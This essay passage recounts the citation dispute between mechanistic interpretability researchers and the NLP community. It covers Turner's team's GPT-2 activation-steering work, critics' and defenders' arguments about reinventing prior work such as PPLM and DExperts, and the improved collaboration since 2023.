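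Merton also saw some use in duplication, because it makes a discovery more likely to happen and to catch on. Independent results can also serve as replications, but only once someone compares them. For example, Subramani and colleagues reported in 2022 that the average of several vectors for a sentence still produced that sentence. Turner's team had read that paper, and their GPT-2-XL post cited the result as further evidence that GPT-2 represents features linearly.

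### The case for reframing

One of Casper's critics defended reinvention more generally. The critic argued that nobody can draw every useful conclusion from what they read, so describing an old idea in a new way can reveal something its inventors missed. People who work out a result themselves also learn how to get such results, which they might not learn from reading the answer. Casper agreed that reframing is sometimes productive but thought it had done harm in his examples. In his view, the new vocabulary of superposition had created "generational confusion and insularity".

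The critic has a point about steering. Turner's team thought of a vector as the difference between two states of the model, which led them to a method that needed no classifier or gradients. It was simple enough for readers to try at once. The team had failed to find a vector for speaking French, but a reader soon made one by taking sentences that switched from English to French partway through and subtracting the same sentences in English. The vector made the smallest GPT-2 write something that looked vaguely like French. A team member tried it on GPT-2-XL, which also switched to French, though its French wasn't very coherent either.

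Defenders of the May post also argued that critics held it to the wrong standard. One compared posting on the forum to submitting a paper to a journal, where reviewers point out omissions and authors fix them. The team responded in roughly this way, adding headings to the review and a paragraph on task arithmetic, and in *ActAdd* they announced a full paper with "a few systematic tests". Readers suggested other related work, including the 2016 study of gender bias in word vectors by Bolukbasi and colleagues, and one recommended their own paper from a 2022 language conference.

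However, journal reviewers usually see a paper before the public does, whereas Kwa called the post the most impressive achievement in alignment before the argument about its novelty began. Steinhardt also thought that many experts had stopped commenting on the forum because of responses like the one Hendrycks received. If so, the forum was losing comments from the people best able to point out missing work.

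Saphra and Wiegreffe criticized the new community for neglecting earlier research, but they also credited it with making interpretability popular. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money, had given millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and students were eager to work on it. These benefits went to interpretability as a whole, and researchers could have had them while also citing PPLM. Reading the earlier work might also have saved some effort. For example, Turner's team found by trial and error that it helps to contrast wanted with unwanted text, which DExperts had already shown.

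### Closer ties since 2023

Relations between the two communities have improved. Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to submit to language conferences, and BlackboxNLP held a panel with them in 2023. The ACL, which runs the main language conferences, dropped a preprint policy that had deterred some of them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka write that the clash eventually led to "a productive dialogue" in which both sides re-evaluated their methods.

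Joint work is better evidence of this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is a research agenda whose authors include Casper and other researchers associated with AI safety, as well as Mor Geva, who studies language models at Tel Aviv University, and Atticus Geiger. In 2023, a reader had accused alignment researchers of neglecting Geiger's work on causal abstraction. Potts, who had worked on it with him, contributed a discussion paper to an August 2025 meeting of academic and industry researchers organised by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts describes scepticism or dismissal from outside as a problem that everyone in the field has faced.

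The vocabulary hasn't become simpler. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a 2026 guide to the field, began as its author's list to keep track of the jargon. The new ties are also mostly among people who study how models work, rather than people who work on controllable text generation.
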